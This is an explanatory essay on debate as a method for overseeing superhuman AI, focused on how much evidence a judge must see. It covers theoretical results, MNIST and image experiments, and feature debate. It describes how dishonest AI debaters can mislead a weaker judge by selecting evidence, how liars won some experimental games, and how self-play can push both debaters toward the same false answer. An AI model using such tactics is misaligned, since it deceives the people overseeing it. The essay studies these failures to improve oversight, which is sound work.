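# Debate as AI oversight when the question is very large and the debaters are superhuman: how much of the evidence must the judge see?

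## How debate works when the judge sees only part of the evidence

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI system, decides which one won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Debate is meant to address a limit on how people train AI. People can show a system how to do some tasks. There are others they can't do themselves but can still judge, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for any person to notice. Developers could train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to that criticism. Debate lets the exchange continue until it reaches something the judge can settle.

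Many questions that people would want debate to help answer depend on more material than a judge could read. The debaters know all of it and choose a few pieces to show the judge. Researchers disagree about how many pieces the judge needs to see.

### The game

Both debaters receive the same question, and each chooses an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The judge's instruction can be simply to pick the debater who said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximizes its own probability of winning.

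Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice argues that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater has nothing more to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is not enough to end it, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned passports. Each debater must also keep to its opening answer, a rule called precommitment, so Alice would lose if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through.

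The judge in this example never hears about the beaches or Alaska's weather in February. A complete case for Bali would be a tree of every point, every counterpoint and every answer to those, but the debate follows only one branch. The hope is that two strong opponents, each looking for the weakest point in the other's case, will end up on the branch that decides the question. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner who cannot tell a good move from a bad one can still count the score at the end of a game between two masters, and the result is some evidence about which of them chose better moves.

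All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, honesty should win under optimal play, where each debater uses the best possible strategy. Training by self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself, should then push the debaters towards honesty. Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, but they say that whether it holds is an empirical question and that the answer may differ between settings. The debates take place during training. Afterwards, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, because it has learned which opening answers survive a challenge.

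### Questions and answers too large to show

The holiday question fits in one line, but other questions include too much material for the judge to view in full. Irving and colleagues mention asking whether a 10-gigapixel photograph of the sky supports cosmic inflation (the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast), and asking which article about cats is the best on the whole internet. An answer can also be too large, such as a 100-page report on whether quantitative easing (the large-scale buying of bonds by central banks) has worked.

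Irving and colleagues apply the same rule to long questions and long answers. The debaters see all the material, and a statement in the debate may include a small part of it, such as a patch of a photograph, a passage from a web page, or a paragraph from the opponent's report. A debater who gives a long answer must still fix the full text at the start. Irving and colleagues see a safety benefit in showing the judge only part of an answer. If one debater has written a report that would do harm if someone read it, the other can warn the judge without showing most of the text.

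The rule requires every revealed part to be genuine. Two debaters could argue forever over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody uncovered it. So something outside the debaters' control, such as a program that copies the passage straight from the original, has to guarantee that the revealed part is genuine. Even then, a dishonest debater can mislead the judge by choosing genuine parts and leaving out the parts around them.

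### Revealing evidence and making claims about it

A debater can reveal a piece of the material or make a claim about what the material contains. The setup guarantees that revealed pieces are genuine, but a claim may be false, and the opponent's freedom to challenge it protects the judge.

Irving and colleagues built a game that shows how debaters' claims can reduce the evidence a judge needs to see. Two people debate whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, before a human judge who cannot see it. The debaters may say whatever they like and draw rectangles to point at places in the picture, but each may reveal only one pixel per game. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to defend "dog", says that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle.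 They go on until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it.

One pixel is enough here because every other statement about colour could have been tested the same way. If Alice lies about a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win, so by staying silent he concedes the point. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew how to play, but they had played only informally and left a proper experiment for later.

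Suppose, for example, that a charity made 1,200 payments last year, 100 in each month, and reported a total of £600,000. Alice says the report is right. Bob says, falsely, that the payments came to £601,000. Alice asks for a breakdown, and Bob gives twelve monthly totals. They have to add up to £601,000, or the judge will notice, so at least one of them must be false. Alice picks a false one, March. Bob then lists the 100 payments for March, and again at least one must be false. Alice picks a payment to a printer. Bob listed it as £1,500, but Alice shows the judge the receipt, which is for £500.

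The judge has checked two sums and looked at one receipt out of 1,200. Had the debaters been able to reveal receipts and say nothing else about them, no small number would have settled the dispute: with 1,199 receipts on the table the total is still open, since the last one could be for any amount. (Kovařík and Carey later studied debates restricted in this way, under the name feature debate.)

Even in the version with claims, the judge has directly seen only that one of Bob's figures was wrong. The judge infers that the other 1,199 payments are as Alice says because Bob failed to show that she was wrong about any of them, and that inference is only as good as Bob's ability and motive to do so. The example is also an easy case, because payments combine by addition. Irving and colleagues say that letting one debater summarize the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary works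 perfectly in such cases, but that it is not clear whether this gives the right outcome when evidence combines in messier ways.

### What counts as a share of the evidence

One way to measure the share of the evidence a judge has seen is to divide the number of revealed pieces by the number of pieces that bear on the answer. In the accounts dispute, that share is 1 in 1,200, or less than 0.1 percent.

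Counted by weight, it depends on how far each piece ought to move someone who reasons correctly. The usual scale is log-odds, the logarithm of the odds for a proposition. If *A* and *B* are the two answers and *e* is a piece of evidence, the weight of *e* is

*w* = log [ P(*e* | *A*) / P(*e* | *B*) ],

the logarithm of how much more probable the piece would be if *A* were true than if *B* were. When the pieces are independent of one another, given either answer, their weights add up. The share by weight is then the sum of the sizes of the revealed weights, ignoring their signs, divided by the same sum over all the pieces.

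The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose the question is whether the charity's treasurer has been stealing, and one of the 1,200 receipts is an obvious forgery with a weight of 6 in natural logarithms, which multiplies the odds of theft by about 400. Each of the other 1,199 has a weight of about 0.001. A judge who sees only the forgery has seen less than a tenth of a percent of the items but more than 80 percent of the weight. If the question is instead whether the charity tends to pay slightly too much for its supplies, every receipt may carry about the same small weight, and a judge who sees one receipt has seen about 1/1,200 of both the items and the weight.

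In the dispute over the total, the printer's receipt alone is almost worthless as evidence, because a payment of £500 is about as likely in a year that came to £601,000 as in one that came to £600,000. The receipt decides the debate because Bob had committed to a different figure. Debaters' claims can make nearly worthless evidence decisive, so a verdict is not necessarily unsound just because the judge saw a tiny share of the evidence, on either measure.

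### Debaters who know more and debaters who think better

Irving and colleagues wanted a method for overseeing AI systems more capable than people, but in 2018 they had few such systems to test it on, so they proposed giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see and limiting how much of it they can pass on. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The photograph game works this way, as does their one experiment with machine debaters, in which the judge saw four or six pixels of a handwritten digit. These experiments have an information gap between debaters and judge, which differs from the ability gap that exists when debaters reason better than the judge.

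Hiding evidence from the judge is a sensible substitute for a gap in ability, but it leaves out a good deal. A judge who has not seen the photograph would recognize the cat immediately if shown it, because nothing in the dispute is beyond the judge's understanding. With a gap in ability, the judge could see all the evidence and still not understand it.

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one inference, which may still be full of terms the judge doesn't know: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and therefore the free functor is unique. The judge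 can follow the form of this argument without knowing what a functor is. Alice cannot switch to another step because she has already committed to where the first error is.

Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this unsettling, and give two reasons. People may be bad at checking statements whose words they do not understand, and one debater might slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw the other debater misses. An experiment with a hidden photograph tests neither worry. It also provides little evidence about what happens when the debaters are far better at persuading than the judge is at resisting persuasion. Irving and colleagues require the debaters to be roughly equal in strength, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Self-play meets this requirement by running the same network on both sides, but both debaters can still be far more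 capable than the judge.

### 722 manuscripts

In 2018, proofs that people couldn't keep up with checking were a thought experiment. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that they came from about 4,000 attempted problems. Some are 170 or 200 pages long. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the families later that month, when none of the manuscripts had been peer reviewed and the repository's catalogue listed their review status as "unchecked".

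A computer can do part of the checking. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the release, OpenAI said it was including versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a machine verifies each logical step, and that more would follow. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). Readers have to check the rest. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Fourteen more needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for mathematics at the frontier (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

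Lean reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In debate terms, a proof that Lean accepts is close to revealed evidence, because anyone can rerun the check. But it is still only a claim that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, and on 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release. OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, also came with Lean code, and a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code did not correspond to the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

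Checking since then has turned up more mistakes. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing proofs, examined eleven of the 722 manuscripts and found mistakes in every one. Liu's own group built the tool, and the sample is small. In November Liu was still describing the release as a set of claims that would be milestones "if correct". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae also cites an article in The Conversation, which says that some of the manuscripts OpenAI corrected had contained flaws that invalidated their conclusions.

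The volume of manuscripts creates an information gap, because a specialist could work through any one of them given enough weeks, but nobody has the weeks for all of them. There are also signs of an ability gap. One manuscript claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the text impossible to read "without AI help". That proof has a Lean certificate. Bad writing accounts for some of her trouble, so the case does not cleanly measure a difference in ability, but a judge with her training is about as good as anyone could hope for in such a debate.

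The amount of evidence and the strength of the debaters can grow separately, and success with one would not guarantee success with the other. Does a judge still reach true verdicts if the material grows a thousandfold, so that the judge sees an ever smaller share of it, while the debaters stay the same? And does the honest debater still win if both debaters reason far better than the judge, even when there is no more material than before?

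## The view that a very small share of the evidence is enough

If debate works as Irving and colleagues hope, a thousandfold increase in the evidence should barely change the judge's task. In the dispute over the charity's accounts, the judge looked at one receipt out of 1,200. With 1.2 million receipts, the debaters would need a few more rounds to break totals into smaller totals, but the judge would still look at only one receipt. The share of the evidence that the judge sees could therefore shrink towards zero without making the verdict less sound.

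In 2018 the case for this view rested mostly on comparisons with games and on a theorem about an idealized judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues worked out how little such a judge has to read.

### Why one path can stand for the whole tree

In a two-move debate, Alice chooses one of three opening arguments and Bob chooses one of three replies to it, so the debate could go nine ways. The judge would side with Alice in some of them and with Bob in others. Alice's position is sound if she has at least one opening after which the judge would side with her whichever reply Bob gives. A judge working without the debaters would have to examine several exchanges, perhaps all nine, to establish this.

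If both debaters play as well as possible, the judge needs to hear only one of the nine exchanges. If Alice has an opening that survives every reply, she picks it and wins whatever Bob says. If she has none, Bob has a winning reply to whatever she picks, and he uses it. Either way, the winner is the side the judge would have chosen after hearing all nine. Working backwards from the last move shows that the same holds for longer debates. With three options at each of 20 moves, the judge hears one of about 3.5 billion possible debates.

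In the holiday question, a simple case, suppose the traveller can say which of any two places is better. Alice then has to open with the best place in the world, because Bob would win by naming a better one. The traveller compares two places without hearing about the others.

Irving and colleagues argue that long arguments are usually long because they branch into many sub-arguments, and a debate follows only one branch. A debate can also shorten a long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before. One debater says what the chain has established by its midpoint, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. Ten such choices narrow a chain of 1,000 steps to a single step.

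For this to work, the judge has to accept that a debater who is wrong on one point can lose, even if every other point was good. Competitive debaters normally lose marks for leaving an opponent's points unanswered, but here Alice may ignore nine of Bob's arguments and attack only the tenth. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may keep believing an emotionally convincing argument after the opponent has shown that a duller argument from the same debater was misleading. They think judges may need explicit instructions about this.

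Some questions can't be settled within the debate's length limit. A debater may give that as the answer, but has to win that argument too. Suppose the question is who will win from some position in a long game, and the debate has room for 100 moves. Alice can answer that the game will last longer than that, and she proves it by surviving 100 moves while Bob tries to beat her.

### Counting primes and adding up a million records

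Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how a debate can narrow a huge question. In a small version, Bob says there are 19 primes below 64, but there are 18. Alice asks him to split his count between the lower and upper halves of the range. His two counts have to add up to 19, so at least one is wrong. Alice picks a wrong count, Bob splits that half again, and they continue until only one number is left.

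| Range in dispute | Bob's counts for the two halves | True counts | Alice disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 50–51 |
| 50–51 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 51 |

Bob ends up claiming that 51 is prime. The judge, who has so far only checked that Bob's counts add up, works out that 51 is 3 times 17 and gives the win to Alice. If Bob had said 18 at the start, he could have given true counts at every step, and no challenge would have succeeded.

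Six halvings were enough for 64 numbers because 64 is 2⁶, and in general 2ⁿ numbers take *n* halvings. To count the primes among the more than 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the debaters would need 100 halvings and the judge would test one number. The best exact counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, or about a million billion in this case.

The same method works for a total over a million records. Suppose a government department has a million invoices and Bob gives a false total. Twenty halvings are enough to reach a single invoice, since 2²⁰ is a little over a million. Bob states 40 subtotals, and the judge checks 20 sums and then looks at one invoice. With a billion invoices, there would be 30 halvings and the judge would still look at only one invoice. The charity's accounts took only two rounds because the debaters split them into more parts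 each time, which made each sum longer for the judge to check.

Precommitment matters at every stage. If Bob could revise a subtotal after seeing which half Alice was going to examine, he could move the error into a half she had already passed over, and she would never find it. Irving and colleagues also say that the debaters must know the correct total for any group of records that comes up, and that the judge must understand how they have marked off each group. This is easy with numbered invoices but would be harder with a million letters of complaint grouped by how reasonable they are. Whether debaters can break down such evidence at all is a separate problem.

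Debaters can also narrow a dispute by repeatedly halving a stretch of time. To defend a claim about how a simulated system will look after a billion steps, Bob says how it looks after half a billion, and Alice disputes either the first half or the second. They keep halving until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. But this works only if each step has one possible result. If chance plays a part, a dishonest debater can choose a convenient outcome at every step and reach a final result that would almost never happen. Each outcome is plausible by itself, as each toss is in a run of 1,000 heads, so the judge can't catch the lie by checking one step. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2023) later designed debates that can handle systems with randomness and require far less computation from the honest debater.

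### What a debate can decide in principle

To find out how far the method extends beyond counting, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program *H*. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The problems such a program can solve alone make up the class P. If one AI system gives it a proposed solution to check, it can also handle the class NP. For example, a completed sudoku grid is quick to check even when the puzzle is large and hard to solve.

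Adding an opponent extends the range again. With two moves, the question becomes whether Alice has some argument *x* such that, for every reply *y* from Bob, the judge accepts her answer to the question *q*. In symbols, this is

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate under optimal play can decide every problem in the class PSPACE.

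PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because the computer can reuse its memory, it may run for an exponential number of steps. For example, it can count the primes among 2ⁿ numbers by going through them one at a time, storing only the current number and a running tally. Another problem in PSPACE is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

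The proof relies on a textbook theorem that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a polynomial-length chain of alternating ∃s and ∀s, with a polynomial-time check at the end. Irving and colleagues let Alice choose the values that follow each ∃ and Bob the values that follow each ∀. Alice then has a winning strategy exactly when the whole chain is true, because each debater can choose the values that most help their side.

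Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve all of PSPACE. They take it as a reason to hope that only the models' ability and people's ability to train them, not the judge, will limit what debate can achieve. But the theorem places no tight limit on how much the judge reads. A polynomial-time judge has time to read a million records from beginning to end. The theorem also does not guarantee that other problems will need as few checks as the prime-counting debate, which needs only one.

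### How few bits the judge must read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much the judge must read. Suppose the evidence is a string of *n* bits, each 0 or 1, and the question has a yes-or-no answer that depends only on those bits. The debaters know the evidence and write their moves into a transcript. The judge can read any bit of the evidence or transcript and use what it finds to decide where to look next. The debate query complexity of the question is the smallest number of bits, from the evidence and transcript together, that the judge must read under the best possible rules of debate for the honest debater to have a strategy that always wins.

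Their main technique, error-pointing, takes four steps:

1. The debaters treat the question as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take in two bits and put out one. The last gate gives the answer.
2. One debater writes down the output of every gate.
3. The other debater names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. (If the written computation ends in the opponent's own answer, the opponent just names the last gate.)
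4. The judge reads which gate it is, then reads that gate's output and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit together.

If the final answer is false, some gate must be wrong, because a computation that starts from the true evidence and makes no mistakes gives the right answer. If every gate is right, the opponent has no error to point to. Identifying one of *s* gates takes log₂ *s* bits, and checking it takes three more, so the debate query complexity is at most log₂ *s* + 3.

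Suppose the evidence is a million bits and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so a judge who had read all but one would often be no closer to knowing it. A chain of 999,999 gates can compute the answer, with each gate recording whether the count so far is odd. The judge needs 20 bits to find the gate the debaters dispute and three to check it. At most two of those 23 bits come from the evidence.

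If the answer depends on all *n* bits of evidence, the judge must read at least log *n* bits. A debater could safely lie about any bit that the judge would never check, so the judge must be able to read any of the *n* bits, even though it reads very few of them in a given debate. Each bit that the judge reads has two possible values, so there are at most two places to look next. A judge who reads ℓ bits therefore has fewer than 2^ℓ^ places where it might look across all possible debates. Those places must include all *n* bits of evidence, so ℓ must be at least log *n*.

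Random spot checks do not get around this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider two bodies of evidence that differ in a single bit but have opposite answers. They construct one transcript that fits both, in which one debater argues as it honestly would in the first case and the other as it honestly would in the second. The judge can tell which case is real only by reading the differing bit. A randomized judge who is wrong at most a third of the time therefore still has to read at least log *n* − 3 bits.

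Error-pointing also works on the judge's own reasoning. In the 2018 theorem, the judge may need a long computation to decide who won. One debater can write out that computation, and the other can point to a mistake in it. If the computation fits in a circuit of *n*³ gates, for example, the new judge reads 3 log *n* + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading some fixed multiple of log *n* bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a help sheet of polynomial length that may differ for each question length. So debate before a judge who reads only a logarithmic number of bits can settle every question that debate before a polynomial-time judge can.

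Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a judge with a million bits of evidence needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is slightly too strong. Twenty is about the base-2 logarithm of a million, which is the minimum number of queries when every bit matters. The number guaranteed to be enough depends on the size of the circuit that computes the answer. If *n* is the number of bits of evidence, a circuit with *n*² gates, a trillion in this case, gives an upper bound of 43 bits, and one with *n*³ gates gives 63, which is still no more than eight characters of text.

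The true requirement may be lower, and proving otherwise would be hard. A proof that the judge needs to see log *n* + 6 bits for some problem in NP (26 bits when *n* is a million) would also show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8*n* gates. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5*n*.

### What the theorem assumes

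The theorem is hard to fault as a reply to the objection that a judge who has seen a millionth of the evidence cannot know the answer, but it is much weaker as a prediction about debates with human judges, because it assumes conditions so favorable to debate.

The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation. In a computation with a trillion gates, one debater must get every value right and the other must be able to find any wrong value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a very small share of the evidence is still enough when the debaters have limited computation. An honest debater might then not find the flaw, and would have nothing to show the judge.

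The checks are also exact, because everyone knows the circuit and the judge can look up what each gate should do. No comparable reference exists for deciding whether a paragraph fairly summarizes a report. The step in which one debater writes out the judge's own reasoning is especially demanding, because no one can write a circuit for how a particular human judge decides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for judges that are large language models or other opaque systems, since the debaters cannot exploit such a judge's structure and the amount it must read might change.

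The debaters can also write as much as they like. In the million-bit example, one debater writes about a million bits so that the judge can read 23. This may be the least troubling condition, because AI systems can write a lot with little effort and a trillion bits fit on an ordinary hard drive. But something has to keep the transcript fixed once the opponent starts looking for errors, or the debater who wrote it could correct the gate that the opponent names.

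Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine whether the judge can read so little when real language models debate. Irving and colleagues ran experiments in 2018, but these were much simpler.

### The pixel that nobody has to reveal

Irving and colleagues say that the photograph game's limit of one pixel per debater isn't serious, because debaters can rely mostly on the threat of revealing a pixel.

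Alice has no reason to lie about any pixel because Bob could expose the lie, and Bob has no reason to reveal a pixel she has described truthfully because that would only help her. If both debaters play perfectly, they may therefore never reveal a pixel, and the judge may reach the right answer about a photograph of any size without seeing any of it. According to Irving and colleagues, the length of the debate and whether the judge understands it limit the game.

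The informal games at OpenAI are weak evidence for this view. Irving and colleagues do not report how many games were played. They say they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard. Some of the honest side's advantage may therefore have come from the limits of human liars, and there is little reason to expect a superhuman debater to share them. Irving and colleagues also concede that someone could accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

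### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested machine debaters on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture has 784 pixels, and the judge saw only four or six of them, about 0.5 or 0.8 percent. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the judge saw a larger share of the ink.

Before the debates, Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a neural network, to name the digit from four or six inked pixels picked at random, and then left it unchanged. It was right 48.2 percent of the time with four random pixels and 59.4 percent with six. The debaters were search programs that had full access to the judge and tried out 10,000 possible continuations before each move, so they played close to the best possible game against it. One always argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing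 pixels, and the winner was the debater whose digit the judge then rated as more likely.

With debate, the judge's accuracy rose to 85.2 percent with four pixels and 88.9 percent with six. The test was demanding for the honest debater, because the liar tried all nine false digits in separate games and won the image if any of them succeeded. Irving and colleagues suggest that debate helps because an image is more likely to contain convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie.

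The liar did have to name its digit before the first pixel was revealed. When Irving and colleagues dropped that rule, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could aim for an 8 or a 9 depending on how the game went. Accuracy then fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four, and the rule raised accuracy more than the two extra pixels did.

Even with precommitment, the liar won 11.1 percent of the six-pixel games. Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. Irving and colleagues think these lies probably succeeded because the rules banned revealing blank pixels. The natural way to show that a digit is not an 8 is to point to an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, which the honest debater could not do.

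These debaters could only say which digit the picture showed. They had no subtotals to split and no false claims about pixels to expose, so the experiment did not test halving or pointing out errors. It showed that a judge can do well with less than 1 percent of a simple picture if two opponents choose the pixels, although it is easy to do better than randomly chosen pixels.

A later version of the experiment, reported in *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, set a higher one. It used harder pictures but not larger ones: digits, items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). The experimenters divided each picture into 36 cells and showed the judge four, or 11 percent. They compared debate with two other methods. In consultancy, a single adviser chooses both the answer and the cells. In the other method, nobody chooses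 the evidence, and the judge's results are averaged over every possible set of four cells. The figures below are for a judge trained only on random cells, as in 2018. For consultancy and debate, they give the percentage of cases in which the adviser or the first debater put forward the right answer.

| | Digits | Clothing | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, four random cells | 60.6 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
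| Judge averaged over all sets of four cells | 93.5 | 79.4 | 49.1 |
| Consultancy | 90.4 | 72.6 | 40.9 |
| Debate, four turns | 95.3 | 79.6 | 47.8 |
| A network that sees the whole picture | 99.2 | 90.5 | 70.9 |

Debate beats the single adviser on all three sets of pictures, but it does little better than averaging on two of them and slightly worse on the third, the colour photographs. Averaging has the advantage of using every cell of the picture, though only four at a time.

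The experimenters also chose, for each picture, the four cells that made the judge most confident in the answer given by the network that saw everything. The judge then did almost as well as that network, scoring 70.2 percent on the colour photographs. Four cells can therefore be enough to lead this judge to the right answer, but they can also mislead it. That is why the single adviser, which was free to pick whichever cells and answer the judge found most convincing, was right only 40.9 percent of the time.

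Debate's advantage over a single adviser (consultancy) disappeared when the experimenters trained judges on the games they would have to decide and told them which answers the players were defending. On the digits, judges then reached 94.4 percent accuracy with consultancy and 94.1 percent with the best form of debate. In another test, players could attach a one-bit signal to each cell they revealed, a very small step towards letting them make claims. Accuracy hardly changed, because the players mostly used the signals to repeat the answer they had already given.

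*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* does not rule out that debate would do better in other settings. In these pictures, a few random cells usually point towards the right answer, so averaging is hard to beat. A few random lines from a book would seldom answer a question about it, so somebody has to choose which lines the judge sees.

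## The view that a sufficient share of the evidence must be shown

A debater who chooses which lines the judge sees also chooses what to leave out, and that debater may be defending a falsehood. Claims limit the damage because the opponent can attack false ones, as in the dispute over the charity's accounts. If debaters can only reveal evidence, the opponent has no false statement to attack, and the verdict depends entirely on what the judge has seen. The case for showing a sufficient share of the evidence comes mostly from studies of this kind of debate.

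Economists worked on the problem before anyone proposed debate for AI systems. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, modelled a listener who must choose between two positions and learns about them only from two informed debaters who disagree. Chevaleyre and Maudet (2006), in *Natural for Optimal Debates*, illustrate their model with five arguments, each of which supports one side or the other. The side with more arguments should win, but the listener can look at only a few of them. Suppose the listener looks at the first two, and Alice wins if both support her and loses otherwise. If arguments 1, 2 and 5 support her, she wins correctly. If arguments 1, 3 and 4 support her, she loses despite having the majority. The five arguments can be divided between the two sides in 32 ways, and this rule gives the wrong verdict in ten of them. Chevaleyre and Maudet describe the listener's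 task as designing the rule that gives the fewest wrong verdicts.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) asked how far AI debates can favor false answers over true ones when the judge has time for only a limited amount of evidence.

### Feature debate

Their model, feature debate, generalizes the experiment in which debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit. A world is an endless list of features, *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃, …, each a number between 0 and 1. A feature might be the brightness of a pixel, or the answer to a yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes. The debaters are asked for the value of some function *f* of these features, and that value also lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, *f* is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

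The debaters know every feature. The judge knows only how probable each possible world was beforehand. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Both debaters announce an answer between 0 and 1 at the same time.
2. A random draw decides who goes first. The debaters take turns for *N* rounds, and in each round each of them reveals one feature that nobody has revealed before.
3. After these 2*N* reveals, the judge uses Bayes' rule to work out the expected value of *f*.
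4. Each debater scores the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief.

If Alice answers 0.9, Bob answers 0.2 and the judge ends at 0.7, Alice scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and Bob scores −0.3.

Kovařík and Carey do not model lies about features because the opponent could expose them, as in the photograph game. Their judge has an accurate prior and makes no calculation errors. Its two weaknesses are that it has limited patience and treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them.

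Once the answers are fixed, the debater with the higher answer tries to push the judge's belief up and the other tries to push it down. The truth affects the score only through the judge's belief, so the best answer to announce is the one the judge will believe after both debaters have pushed as hard as they can. If it matters who speaks last, there may be a range of equally good answers. When the judge's final belief is false, both debaters do best by announcing the same false answer, and neither defends the truth. Debaters trained by self-play would learn to do this.

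### N features, and one more

Suppose *f* depends on at most *N* features. Each debater has *N* turns, so either can reveal every relevant feature alone, and the judge then knows *f* exactly. Neither debater can make the judge's belief end up too high or too low, because the opponent wants to move it the other way and can force it back to the true value. The judge's belief therefore ends at the truth, which is the only best answer to announce.

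This guarantee holds even if the world contains billions of features, as long as no more than *N* of them bear on the question. The judge may see only a tiny share of the world, but there must be time to show every relevant feature.

With *N* + 1 relevant features, the guarantee disappears. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error, meaning the distance between the winning answer and the truth, can then reach 1, the maximum, in the worst case. For some questions, the expected error over all the worlds that the judge considers possible is 1/2. Their proofs use conjunction and parity questions. Kovařík and Carey also describe a third kind of question, in which one debater keeps raising objections that take a long time to answer.

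### Twenty locked doors

Suppose the question is whether all 20 doors in a building are locked, and they are. Alice, who says yes, has to show the judge all 20. Bob, who says no, has no unlocked door to show, but he doesn't need one. He spends his turns revealing the colour of the carpets and leaves the doors to Alice.

Suppose the judge initially thinks each door has a 50 percent chance of being locked, regardless of the others. The probability that all 20 are locked is then about one in a million. After Alice has shown ten locked doors, which is half of the relevant evidence, the judge still gives her answer a probability of only 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 percent. After 19, the probability is 1 in 2. In a ten-round debate, both debaters would do best to announce about 0.1 percent, even though all 20 doors are locked.

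If one door had been open, the honest debater could have settled the question by revealing that door. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a more complex argument than the other. How much the honest debater must show depends on which answer is true, which the judge doesn't know in advance.

If each door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, leaving one out produces an error of 1/2. Kovařík and Carey get an error of 1 by letting each feature take any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and making the answer yes only if every relevant feature is exactly 1. The judge assigns probability 0 to a feature being exactly 1, so the judge's belief that the answer is yes stays at 0 until the last relevant feature is shown. A less extreme prior has nearly the same effect. If the judge expects only one door in a hundred to be locked, then after seeing 19 locked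 doors the judge gives a 1 percent probability that all 20 are locked, and the error is 0.99.

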